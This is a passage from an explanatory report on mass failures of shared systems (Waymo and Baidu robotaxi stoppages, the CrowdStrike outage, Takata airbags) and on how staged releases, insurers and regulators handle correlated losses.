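More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but this figure counts a car that waited two minutes the same as one that waited forty. The durations would show how much road the cars blocked and for how long, but Waymo treats them as confidential. At a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in early January that the company had been slow to release even the totals.

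People had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo told KQED that its crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two more. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. The city believes that responders moved cars in at least four incidents, and that its staff were too busy to record every case.

SFMTA used calls and staff reports to identify 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, one of which was 41 minutes late.

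Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours with the locations of stuck cars. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

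The dispatchers had little time to spare. The city's 911 line received 43 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58 per cent more. Most of the 911 calls were unrelated to driverless cars, and the city concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout.

Waymo and the city both had an interest in how regulators read these figures. Waymo was arguing against new rules, while the city wanted more data and stricter planning requirements. Their accounts are still fairly consistent, because Waymo counted stops and the city counted the resulting problems that people had time to report.

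### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped taxis at about nine in the evening. In a statement the next day, they gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and said the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

The number of cars is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) attributes a figure of more than 100 to the police statement. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report, attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. 김's Korean newspaper article *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) reports only dozens.

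One passenger's car moved off a little jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a driving system malfunction and a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached customer service, who said there was a network fault. The passenger then got out. Other passengers were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to open the door. Local media reported that some people stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The five-minute estimate was presumably based on only one car needing help.

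Later reports described worse problems. In July, 김 wrote that some cars' emergency calls had not worked properly and that there had been rear-end collisions. The collisions don't contradict the police account, since a collision can damage cars without hurting anyone. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from August, describes a passenger whose emergency calls the system repeatedly cut off, and who rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

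The same report calls the event a fault in the cloud system, the central computers the cars connect to. An industry source quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought it more likely that something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-checks. Both could be true if the servers failed and each car's self-check detected the failure and stopped it. Baidu had not published a cause by early September. Wuhan's transport bureau had said on 2 April that the findings of its investigation would be made public.

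Reports of the fleet's size also conflict. The Los Angeles Times reports that Baidu has hundreds of taxis in Wuhan and just over 1,000 in total, mostly in China. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone. If 100 cars stopped, they would be a tenth of a local fleet of 1,000 or a third of a fleet of 300. These figures also don't show how many cars were on the road at nine in the evening, so it isn't clear whether the fault stopped nearly all the cars it could have affected or only a minority of them.

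The Los Angeles Times describes the stoppage as the first of its kind reported in China. Baidu launched the service in August 2021, and one event in about four and a half years is too few to estimate precisely how often such stoppages happen.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that by late July China was again authorising robotaxis after a pause of several months. In early August, passengers in three outlying districts of Wuhan could order Apollo Go cars again. FintecDaily describes a cautious return that kept to simpler roads and avoided the busy centre. Users in the economic development zone completed trips, while those in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

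The four-month suspension after the failure also meant that Wuhan lost up to 20,000 trips a day, assuming the upper estimate of 1,000 cars and the service's peak of about 20 trips per car per day. Human taxi drivers could take those passengers, but a city would lose that fallback if its taxi trade disappeared.

### An outside shock and an internal fault

San Francisco's cars could still drive, and nearly all of them eventually did, but first they had to wait for remote assistants to respond to their requests. More assistants or fewer requests would have shortened the wait. If Wuhan's cars had lost contact with their servers, extra assistants could not have reached them.

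The contrast between the two cities is imperfect. Some Wuhan passengers had trouble reaching customer service, so the helpers there were probably overloaded too. In San Francisco, the dark traffic signals were an external shock, but they caused a mass stoppage only because every Waymo car followed the same rule about when to ask for help.

The stops in San Francisco were spread over an afternoon and evening, and a car could stall, recover and stall again. The stoppage in Wuhan seems closer to a strictly simultaneous failure. Having two taxi companies in each city would have helped more in Wuhan, where the fault lay in one company's system. A blackout like San Francisco's turns off the traffic lights for every company's cars, and two cautious designs might both stop.

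In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, describes another way delays can build up. He noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front is tenth in the queue for help, operators may first answer nine cars that can't move until it does. An operator has to work out which car to free first, and Smith suspects that this is difficult when the system treats each car separately. He also suggests that companies may have poor methods for sorting requests when they receive more than they can handle, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

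### When stopping is the safe choice

It is reasonable for one driverless taxi to wait for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because crossing at the wrong moment could kill someone. But hundreds of waiting taxis can block an ambulance that none of them can detect.

Smith doubts that a pause of this kind should count as a safe stop. Under the industry's standard definitions, a "level 4" car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a "level 3" car may rely on a person to take over. He says a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. For four years he has urged the body that writes the definitions to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. A stricter definition would make it harder for a company to describe a blocked lane as the system working as intended,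 though it would not itself get stopped cars moving.

In the cars' defense, nobody reported a death in either city, and stopping may have been safer than driving on. It surely was safer for a car that had lost the ability to drive. The hundred cars that stopped apparently caused some collisions but no injuries, and they could have killed many people if they had continued blindly along an elevated road.

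A car that can still detect its surroundings and steer can take the next exit or pull over to the kerb instead of stopping where it is. Baidu hasn't published the cause of the Wuhan failure, so it is unclear whether those cars could have done so. The passenger's screen showed "driving system malfunction", which suggests that they could not, but customer service described a "network fault", which suggests that they might have been able to.

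The reply is weaker for San Francisco, where the cars were crossing most dark signals unaided. Suppose that crossing without asking for confirmation would have added a one in 100,000 chance of an injury crash at each signal, a large extra risk equal to that of about 15 miles of Waymo's ordinary driving. Over 7,000 crossings, it would have caused an average of 0.07 injury crashes, or one in every 14 blackouts of this size. On these invented figures, the harm from delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes could easily outweigh the harm from the crashes avoided, depending on the patient's condition. The city's filing gives no information about the patient.

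Waymo seems to have reached a similar view, since its main remedy is to let the cars cross more decisively. But most of the gridlock would have happened without its cars. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the number of failed traffic signals, and human drivers also get stuck at junctions where the signals are out.

### The fireworks jam of July 2026

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, with no power outage and no reported software failure. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens stalled in the traffic afterwards and several ran out of charge.

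The jam made itself worse because electric cars use power while they wait, and each car with a flat battery made the cars behind it wait longer. Trock (2026) writes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to get in and clear the cars. Any electric car can run flat in a jam, but a human driver can steer while other people push. Trock also describes two Waymo cars that drove over fireworks in the street and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, but this looks like another case of cars with the same program making the same mistake.

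### Waymo's remedies

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff could respond sooner. It had also created a way to tell cars that their region was blacked out, so that they would send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by urgency. It did not say how many people it had hired.

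Reducing the number of questions the cars send is probably a better remedy than hiring people to answer them, but it removes some protection against cars crossing when they shouldn't. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that crosses more decisively still has to detect the officer. A regional mark is also another component the cars share, so if it were wrong, every car in the region would receive the same wrong information.

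Neither Waymo's filing nor the published accounts of its testimony include test results for any of these preparations. Another large blackout would test them properly. The fireworks jam took hours to clear, which is not encouraging, but it tested only the general preparations, because an alert that counts questions about dark signals should not go off when the signals are working.

The supervisors also asked about the location of the remote assistants, some of whom work in the Philippines. Waymo answered that location had made no difference during the blackout. That is plausible, because the cars were waiting for a free assistant and distance adds very little to the delay. Location might matter in a disaster that damaged the city's communications, although cars could then lose contact with assistants in California too.

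### Rules for hotlines and remote help

A California law, AB 1777, requires operators of driverless cars to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The deadline was 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks jam. Meeting this requirement need not be expensive. The dispatchers made their 31 calls in December over about five hours. Two people answering only those calls, at five minutes each, would have kept the average wait to about 20 seconds, according to the earlier queue formula.

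Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the supervisors that even when firefighters reach a remote operator quickly, the operator sometimes can't move the car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. The city would prefer to keep cars away from emergencies. It already sends companies messages to avoid an area. It sent two about the fire on the evening of the blackout, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo car was still blocking a street nearby at 5:43. The fire and emergency departments want these messages to go straight into the cars' software. Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

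Waymo has opposed a similar standard for passengers. In its January filing, it argued that a required response time for customer support would limit the flexibility it needs as its fleet grows, and that companies should describe the times they expect in their safety plans. Staffing needs will change as the cars improve, but an expected time is of little use for judging support when many cars stop together unless the plan also states how many might call at once.

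### Who can impose conditions

San Francisco could question Waymo but had little power to make demands. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the March hearing lasted most of an afternoon and ended with a vote to file it, which imposed nothing on the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The commission has refused to give cities a veto. Waymo defends that decision by arguing that local vetoes would create a patchwork of rules.

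San Diego's transit agency ran into this division of powers in 2026, when Waymo sought approval for a safety plan covering more of the state. The agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission found the objection outside the scope of its review because the motor vehicle department is responsible for safe operation on the road.

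Commission staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions. Waymo's plan covered its response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders, and the staff approved it in August. They were checking whether the plan met the commission's requirements, which is a much weaker test than watching the company handle a hundred stranded cars.

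In its February filing, the city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, make companies share data on where and how long their cars stop, and have them rehearse with local agencies, on the road if necessary. Smith favours involving local officials, whom he calls "best informed and yet least empowered". He also thinks first responders are in effect subsidising the industry. Fast Company obtained records from the city's traffic management centre, and Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) uses that reporting to make much the same argument more harshly.

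After the fireworks jam, Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary that "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." He generally supports driverless cars, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, has proposed limiting self-driving cars to 5 per cent of the state's ride-hailing vehicles. Drivers have an interest in such a cap, but it would also limit how many cars could stop together. However, any injuries that the excluded cars would have prevented would still happen.

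China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require cars to cope locally when communication fails. If a lost connection stopped the Wuhan cars, the standard would address the cause directly, but it is still a draft, so there is no evidence yet that it works. It would have helped less in San Francisco, where the cars had working sensors and, as far as is known, a working connection. Those cars waited because they were programmed to ask before proceeding, so they would also have needed permission to act alone.

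A major earthquake could darken traffic signals, as in San Francisco, and cut communications, as may have happened in Wuhan, while also damaging the roads that recovery crews need. San Francisco already plans for such an earthquake and is concerned that stalled cars would block evacuation routes. A company could cut the connection to fifty empty cars at night and then try to clear them, which would provide some evidence, before an emergency, of whether it could clear stalled cars during one.

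## A faulty update and a faulty part

The American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers on 19 July 2024 and explained how within three weeks, which Baidu did not do after the Wuhan stoppage. CrowdStrike's software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and blocks malicious programs without waiting for a person to decide. The Japanese company Takata supplied a simpler safety product, the inflators that fill airbags in a crash. Some of them exploded and killed people in the cars, one at a time, over more than a decade.

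Neither failure came from an AI decision. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that AI was not responsible for the decision to send the update, according to the hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). An inflator contains no software. The two cases therefore don't show how often an AI system might misjudge a road or a gunman. But driving software is also updated, and driverless cars also contain parts from outside suppliers, so it still matters how these faults got past testing and how long they took to repair.

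### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike changes Falcon's program code fairly rarely, but it sends 10 to 12 small data files a day that describe new kinds of attack. In February 2024, a new version of the code added a way to describe attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20.

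At first this did no harm. The test files and the first four releases to customers accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value there. The program that checked the file before release was also written as if Falcon would have 21 values, so it let the file through. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, accessed an invalid memory address instead, and crashed.

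When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working. But this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so all of Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike loads it early in start-up to catch attacks that begin before other programs are running. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), Falcon saves these data files on the computer's disk. A restarted computer would therefore load the same file and could crash again before downloading a correction.

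CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that first connected after that were unaffected. The customers' computers had shared the mismatch for nearly five months without it causing a failure. Many computers failed at once because CrowdStrike sent the file that triggered the fault to every customer in one session, whereas the F-22s triggered theirs by flying to the date line.

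### Less than one per cent of Windows computers

Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. It attributed the large effects to the kind of organisation that uses CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and 43 of the 50 US states. If the same number of crashes had hit Windows computers at random, many more would have been in homes and small offices.

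A disaster of this kind can evidently happen when only part of a population adopts the same system, whereas the argument's first premise supposes that all of it does. CrowdStrike had only 17.7 per cent of the market for such software, but that was enough because many important organisations used it, much as a few busy junctions carry most of Boston's routes.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion. At the hearing, Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, suggested that American Airlines had kept some of its systems running because they were different from the rest. He was speaking from memory, but using different systems within a company should help in this way.

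The outage's effect on emergency lines depended largely on what fallback was available. In Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach a 911 operator, who took down the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Middletown, Ohio, police announced that 911 calls were not getting through. In parts of Alaska, 911 service was down at least intermittently for about seven hours (Anchorage Daily News, *International tech outage ripples into Alaska's 911, airport, hospital and court systems*, 2024). New Hampshire switched to backup systems and had fully restored its 911 servers by about 4 a.m., according to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024). The telephone networks kept working, so police elsewhere could give people other numbers to call.

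Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all non-urgent operations and appointments (Fortune, 2024). Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers crashed across the hospital's parent organisation and that staff there went back to paper records.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the wider effect on hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They regularly scanned the internet to check whether the systems of American hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software were responding. Immediately after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals showed a disruption. Of the 1,098 services they found to be down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. By their count, 58 per cent of services recovered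 within six hours and about 8 per cent were down for more than two days.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. It objected that the researchers had not checked whether the hospitals' systems ran Windows or Falcon, and had not accounted for a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service at about the same time. That is a fair criticism of the claim about any single hospital. But something unusual clearly happened on the day of the update, when connections to patient records failed 128 times, compared with about six times a day in the two weeks before.

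This evidence covers 299 of the 759 hospitals. The other 460 count only because the number of their internet addresses that responded was at least two standard deviations from normal, which would be true of some hospitals on any day. CrowdStrike could therefore have disrupted far fewer than 759 hospitals. The study also didn't measure harm to patients, so it can't show whether the outage killed anyone.

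### Ten days of repairs by hand

CrowdStrike could withdraw the faulty file centrally, but at first it couldn't repair the crashed computers that way. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* explains that somebody had to go to each computer and delete the file. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, but setting it up required administrator rights (SecurityWeek, 2024). At ten minutes per computer, a hundred technicians would have needed 75 hours to repair the 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham.

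CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to more than 97 per cent of its level before the update by the 24th, and about 99 per cent by the 29th. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete by the 29th. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still awaiting repair on the 24th must have been higher than 3 per cent.

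Waymo's updates reached its whole fleet in days because the cars could still run and connect. If an update left cars unable to start, a technician might have to visit each one.

### Takata's inflators

An airbag has to fill in a few hundredths of a second, so its inflator burns a solid propellant to produce gas quickly. Takata used a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight* attributes the ruptures of Takata's inflators to long-term exposure to high heat and humidity. This exposure can damage the propellant, which then burns too fast and bursts the inflator's metal casing, throwing fragments at the person behind the airbag.

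According to NHTSA, most of the fatal explosions followed minor collisions that the victims should have been able to walk away from. Those victims would probably have survived without an airbag.

Recalls of Takata's air bag inflators began in 2008. Spokane Public Radio's *Takata agrees to declare nearly 34M air bags defective* (2015) reports that by May 2015 the inflators had been linked to six deaths worldwide, and that it was still unclear why they malfunctioned. Until then, the recalls of passenger-side inflators had covered only areas of high humidity. A year later, NHTSA confirmed the root cause and added an estimated 35 to 40 million inflators to the 28.8 million already under recall. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Takata Recall Hits Home* (2018), carmakers were due to recall the last of them by December 2019, 11 years after the first recall.

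The American death toll also rose slowly. It was ten in May 2016 and 11 that October (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Box 6-C Air Bag Recall*, 2017). It had reached 18 by January 2021, when NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) counted about 67 million recalled inflators. An older worldwide count was at least 23 deaths and more than 300 injuries. CBT News' *New Takata airbag death, NHTSA reminds drivers to check for recalls* describes a later death, which the carmaker Stellantis confirmed after nearly 13 years of recalls.

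Eighteen deaths among 67 million inflators is one for every 3.7 million. A police officer or mechanic who saw one such death would be very unlikely to see another, and could easily attribute it to the collision. Someone who collected reports from many carmakers could see the pattern much more easily. Nineteen carmakers had used the defective inflators, so a family that bought cars of two different makes could still have the same defect in both.

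NHTSA has estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017, including roughly 2,800 in 2017. The 2017 figure is about 150 times the 18 deaths these inflators caused. These estimates are a strong reason to keep airbags in cars, but they don't justify using this propellant, because other suppliers' airbags saved lives without the defect.

Repairs were slow because owners had to take their cars to a dealer, and NHTSA warned that parts for some vehicles would not be available until set dates. Carmakers made 7.5 million repairs in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), and nearly 5 million in 2020. By January 2021 they had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million inflators. At the 2020 rate, the remaining 17 million would take more than three years.

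| | CrowdStrike's update | Takata's inflators |
|---|---|---|
| Devices involved | 8.5 million computers | About 67 million inflators in the United States |
| When they failed | Mostly within 78 minutes | One by one, over more than ten years |
| Time to identify the fault | Faulty file withdrawn after 78 minutes | Root cause confirmed more than seven years after the first recall |
| Progress of repairs | Nearly complete after ten days | About three quarters complete after 12 years |
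| Deaths | Not measured | 18 in the United States by January 2021 |

The squared measure of harm used earlier would be a poor way to rank these events. It counts 18 deaths on separate days as 18 units, but 18 deaths on one day as 324. The measure accounts for blocked streets and overloaded helpers, but not for the extra years in which people can keep dying from a hidden defect.

### How staged release works

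The earlier formula for failure-free miles and days also gives the chance that a staged release will catch a fault. If the fault appears in a fraction p of devices during the trial, the chance that a first group of n devices reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that appears in one device in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. On average, three of the 3,000 devices would fail. The table gives results for rarer and more common faults, and the number of devices that would fail if all 8.5 million received the update at once.

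| Devices in which the fault shows | Chance that 3,000 devices reveal it | Failures among 8.5 million devices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 8,500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 8,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 850 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 85 |

Among faults that appear quickly, staging is most likely to catch the ones that would do the most damage. CrowdStrike's July file could crash any Windows computer that received it and had a recent version of Falcon, so sending it to ten computers first would probably have exposed the fault. Meyers told Congress that the company had already been releasing its code in stages, but had not treated the data files as code. Luu found the same carelessness about configuration changes in other companies' accounts of their outages.

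The 95 per cent figure assumes that engineers recognise that the update caused the first failure. Suppose one computer in 100 crashes in an ordinary week for some other reason. A group of 3,000 would then have about 30 crashes, give or take five, and three more from the update could easily go unnoticed. The group would need about 90,000 computers for the extra crashes to stand out clearly, at three standard deviations above normal.

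### Faults that pass every stage

A trial can also end before anything triggers the fault, as seems to have happened with Waymo's school-bus flaw. Suppose a fault will affect one device in 1,000 over a year, at random times. A one-week trial of 3,000 devices has less than a 6 per cent chance of revealing it. A year-long trial would raise this to 95 per cent, but few companies would hold back an update for that long.

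Even a very large first group won't reveal a fault triggered by 29 February if the trial takes place in June. A trial of driverless cars in Phoenix is unlikely to show how they handle snow. Engineers can set the clocks forward in a laboratory and choose test cities with different weather, but they first have to realise that the date or the weather might matter. They can also leave part of the fleet on the previous version, which limits the damage if the fault is new but not if both versions have it.

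CrowdStrike released the February code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to customers in general, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of these stages exposed the mismatch because no file yet required a value in the 21st field. Releasing the July file in stages would have exposed it within minutes. Companies therefore need to stage the data that a program reads as well as the program itself.

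Takata's defective inflators would have passed almost any trial when new, because they had not yet been exposed to years of heat and humidity. Engineers can age a part artificially in a hot, damp chamber, but the test is reliable only if the chamber closely reproduces the conditions inside a car parked in Florida for a decade.

Staging also delays protection. Customers can now choose to receive CrowdStrike's files early, later or not at all, and Meyers warned that those who wait go without the latest information about threats. Suppose that delaying each file by a day lets attackers take over one in 100,000 of the 8.5 million computers. With about 4,000 files a year, attackers would take over about 340,000 computers a year. A crash of all 8.5 million once a decade averages 850,000 crashed computers a year, but a crash usually does less harm than an intruder. On these invented figures, a one-day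 delay could do as much damage as it prevents. A one-hour delay would let attackers take over only about 14,000 computers a year and would still have given enough time to catch the July fault.

Meyers recommended the early-adopter option for updates to customers' test systems and suggested that customers could make critical systems wait longer. This protects hospitals from an obvious fault, but the test computers may not have the same equipment and software as the ones used on a ward.

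### Later changes and later outages

CrowdStrike corrected the missing input and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it. The company also changed the checking program, began testing every new data file and releasing these files in stages, and hired two outside companies to review the code.

Staging such updates was not new. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. The company then began releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and added a way for computers to return automatically to a working state.

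Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer releases and ways for their products to do more outside the kernel, where a crash would usually stop only one program. But Meyers argued that security software needs kernel access to monitor a computer and to stop attackers from disabling the software. Microsoft has since added Quick Machine Recovery to Windows 11. It lets a computer that can't start go online in a recovery mode and look for a fix. This addresses the slowest part of the July repair, though it can't help a computer without an internet connection.

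The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 had a similar cause. A data file grew larger than the company's bot-scoring program could accept, and the program crashed. But Cloudflare runs this program on its own servers, so its engineers could replace the file without visiting customers, and most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a power failure, not a software fault, but it disrupted some of the same services. *When the lights went out*, a paper on its effects on Portugal's health service, reports that electronic patient records became inaccessible within minutes and that the 112 emergency line was unreachable for a time. The health minister said that unanswered calls were dealt with later. Many hospitals went back to paper, as American hospitals had in July 2024. But the blackout also shut down mobile networks and landlines,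 so Portuguese hospitals could not phone one another or the emergency services.

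## How insurers, regulators and the public weigh one large loss

Suppose a shared driving program prevents 10,000 deaths a year and fails across the whole fleet once a century on average. It prevents a million deaths between failures, so a failure would have to kill a million people to cancel the benefit. The figures are only an illustration, but the same calculation works for any system:

Break-even deaths per failure = deaths prevented per year ÷ failures per year

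| Deaths prevented per year | One failure in 10 years | One in 100 years | One in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million |

A million deaths would mean one death in every car on the road in nearly seven cities the size of Boston, and ten thousand would mean one in every fifteenth car on the road in Boston.

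Uncertainty about the benefit makes little difference to the average. A program that is equally likely to prevent 5,000 or 15,000 deaths a year, and that fails once a century, still breaks even at a million deaths per failure. Uncertainty about the frequency of failure matters much more. If rates of once a decade and once in 1,000 years seem equally likely, the average is about one failure in 20 years, rather than the one in 100 that may look like a fair compromise. This lowers the break-even to about 200,000 deaths per failure.

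Waymo's record doesn't yet show how many deaths its cars prevent, and three years without a fleet-wide failure can't rule out a rate of one a year. At that rate, failures that each killed 10,000 people would be enough to cancel out the benefit of a program that prevents 10,000 deaths a year.

The calculation also counts every death equally. Someone who thinks deaths are worse when they happen together could count an event that kills N people as N^a separate deaths, where the exponent a is greater than 1. In the first example, the break-even falls from a million deaths to 100,000 if a is 1.2, and to 1,000 if a is 2. The choice of exponent can therefore matter as much as the frequency of failures.

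### Why insurers avoid losses that arrive together

Insurers have a financial reason to give large losses extra weight. If 10,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year, and an insurer charges each of them $1,300, it collects $13 million and expects to pay $10 million. When the losses are independent, the insurer will have about 100 claims a year, give or take ten, and the premiums will nearly always cover them.

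If one fault causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Saving that much from premiums would take 77 years, and the fault could occur in the first year. The insurer could ask investors to commit money to cover the shortfall. If they wanted 8 per cent a year for the risk, each customer's premium would rise to about $8,300, even though the average loss per customer would still be $1,000.

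Insurers cover some losses that arrive together, such as hurricane damage. They limit how many houses they insure on one coast and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies that also cover risks elsewhere. But a fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers everywhere at once. aicentral argues in *The coverage gap* that insurers can no longer assume that losses are independent when so many companies rely on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

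In 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies, according to *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* in Tom's Hardware. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). The related claims could be harder to absorb even if they averaged $40,000 and so also came to $400 million. This is probably because an insurer can cap in advance what it pays on one company's policy, whereas a shared fault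 could trigger thousands of policies, each with its own cap.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harmful advertising, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Some insurers also exclude any event in which one AI failure affects many customers. But leading cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI.

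Verisk's exclusion wording concerns generative AI, and many of the cases that worry insurers involve chatbots, false statements and fraud. The new exclusions therefore don't show that driverless cars are uninsurable. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, says that accidents involving driverless cars often fit existing liability policies.

The companies making these statements also have commercial interests. An insurer that excludes AI from an ordinary policy can charge extra to cover it separately. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says that the billions of dollars of cover the biggest AI companies want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report). Marsh, the largest broker, negotiates for insurance buyers and called the exclusions a "backward step".

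Still, the amounts insurers offer suggest that their caution is real. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, limits its policy for AI errors to $50 million. Some in the industry want the American government to cover the largest liabilities, which would move the cost of a disaster to taxpayers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues instead that insurers should push their customers to manage the risk. For example, an insurer could require staged releases as a condition of covering a shared driving program.

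### Frequency and number of deaths

Safety regulators often compare large accidents on a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least that many people.

For example, a chemical plant might have an accident that kills one person once in 100 years, one that kills ten once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. The height of the curve at N = 10 is the sum of the frequencies of the second and third accidents, or 1.1 per 1,000 years. At N = 50, the height is one per 10,000 years, because only the third kills that many people.

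The British criterion comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example meets this criterion. HSE based the figure on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

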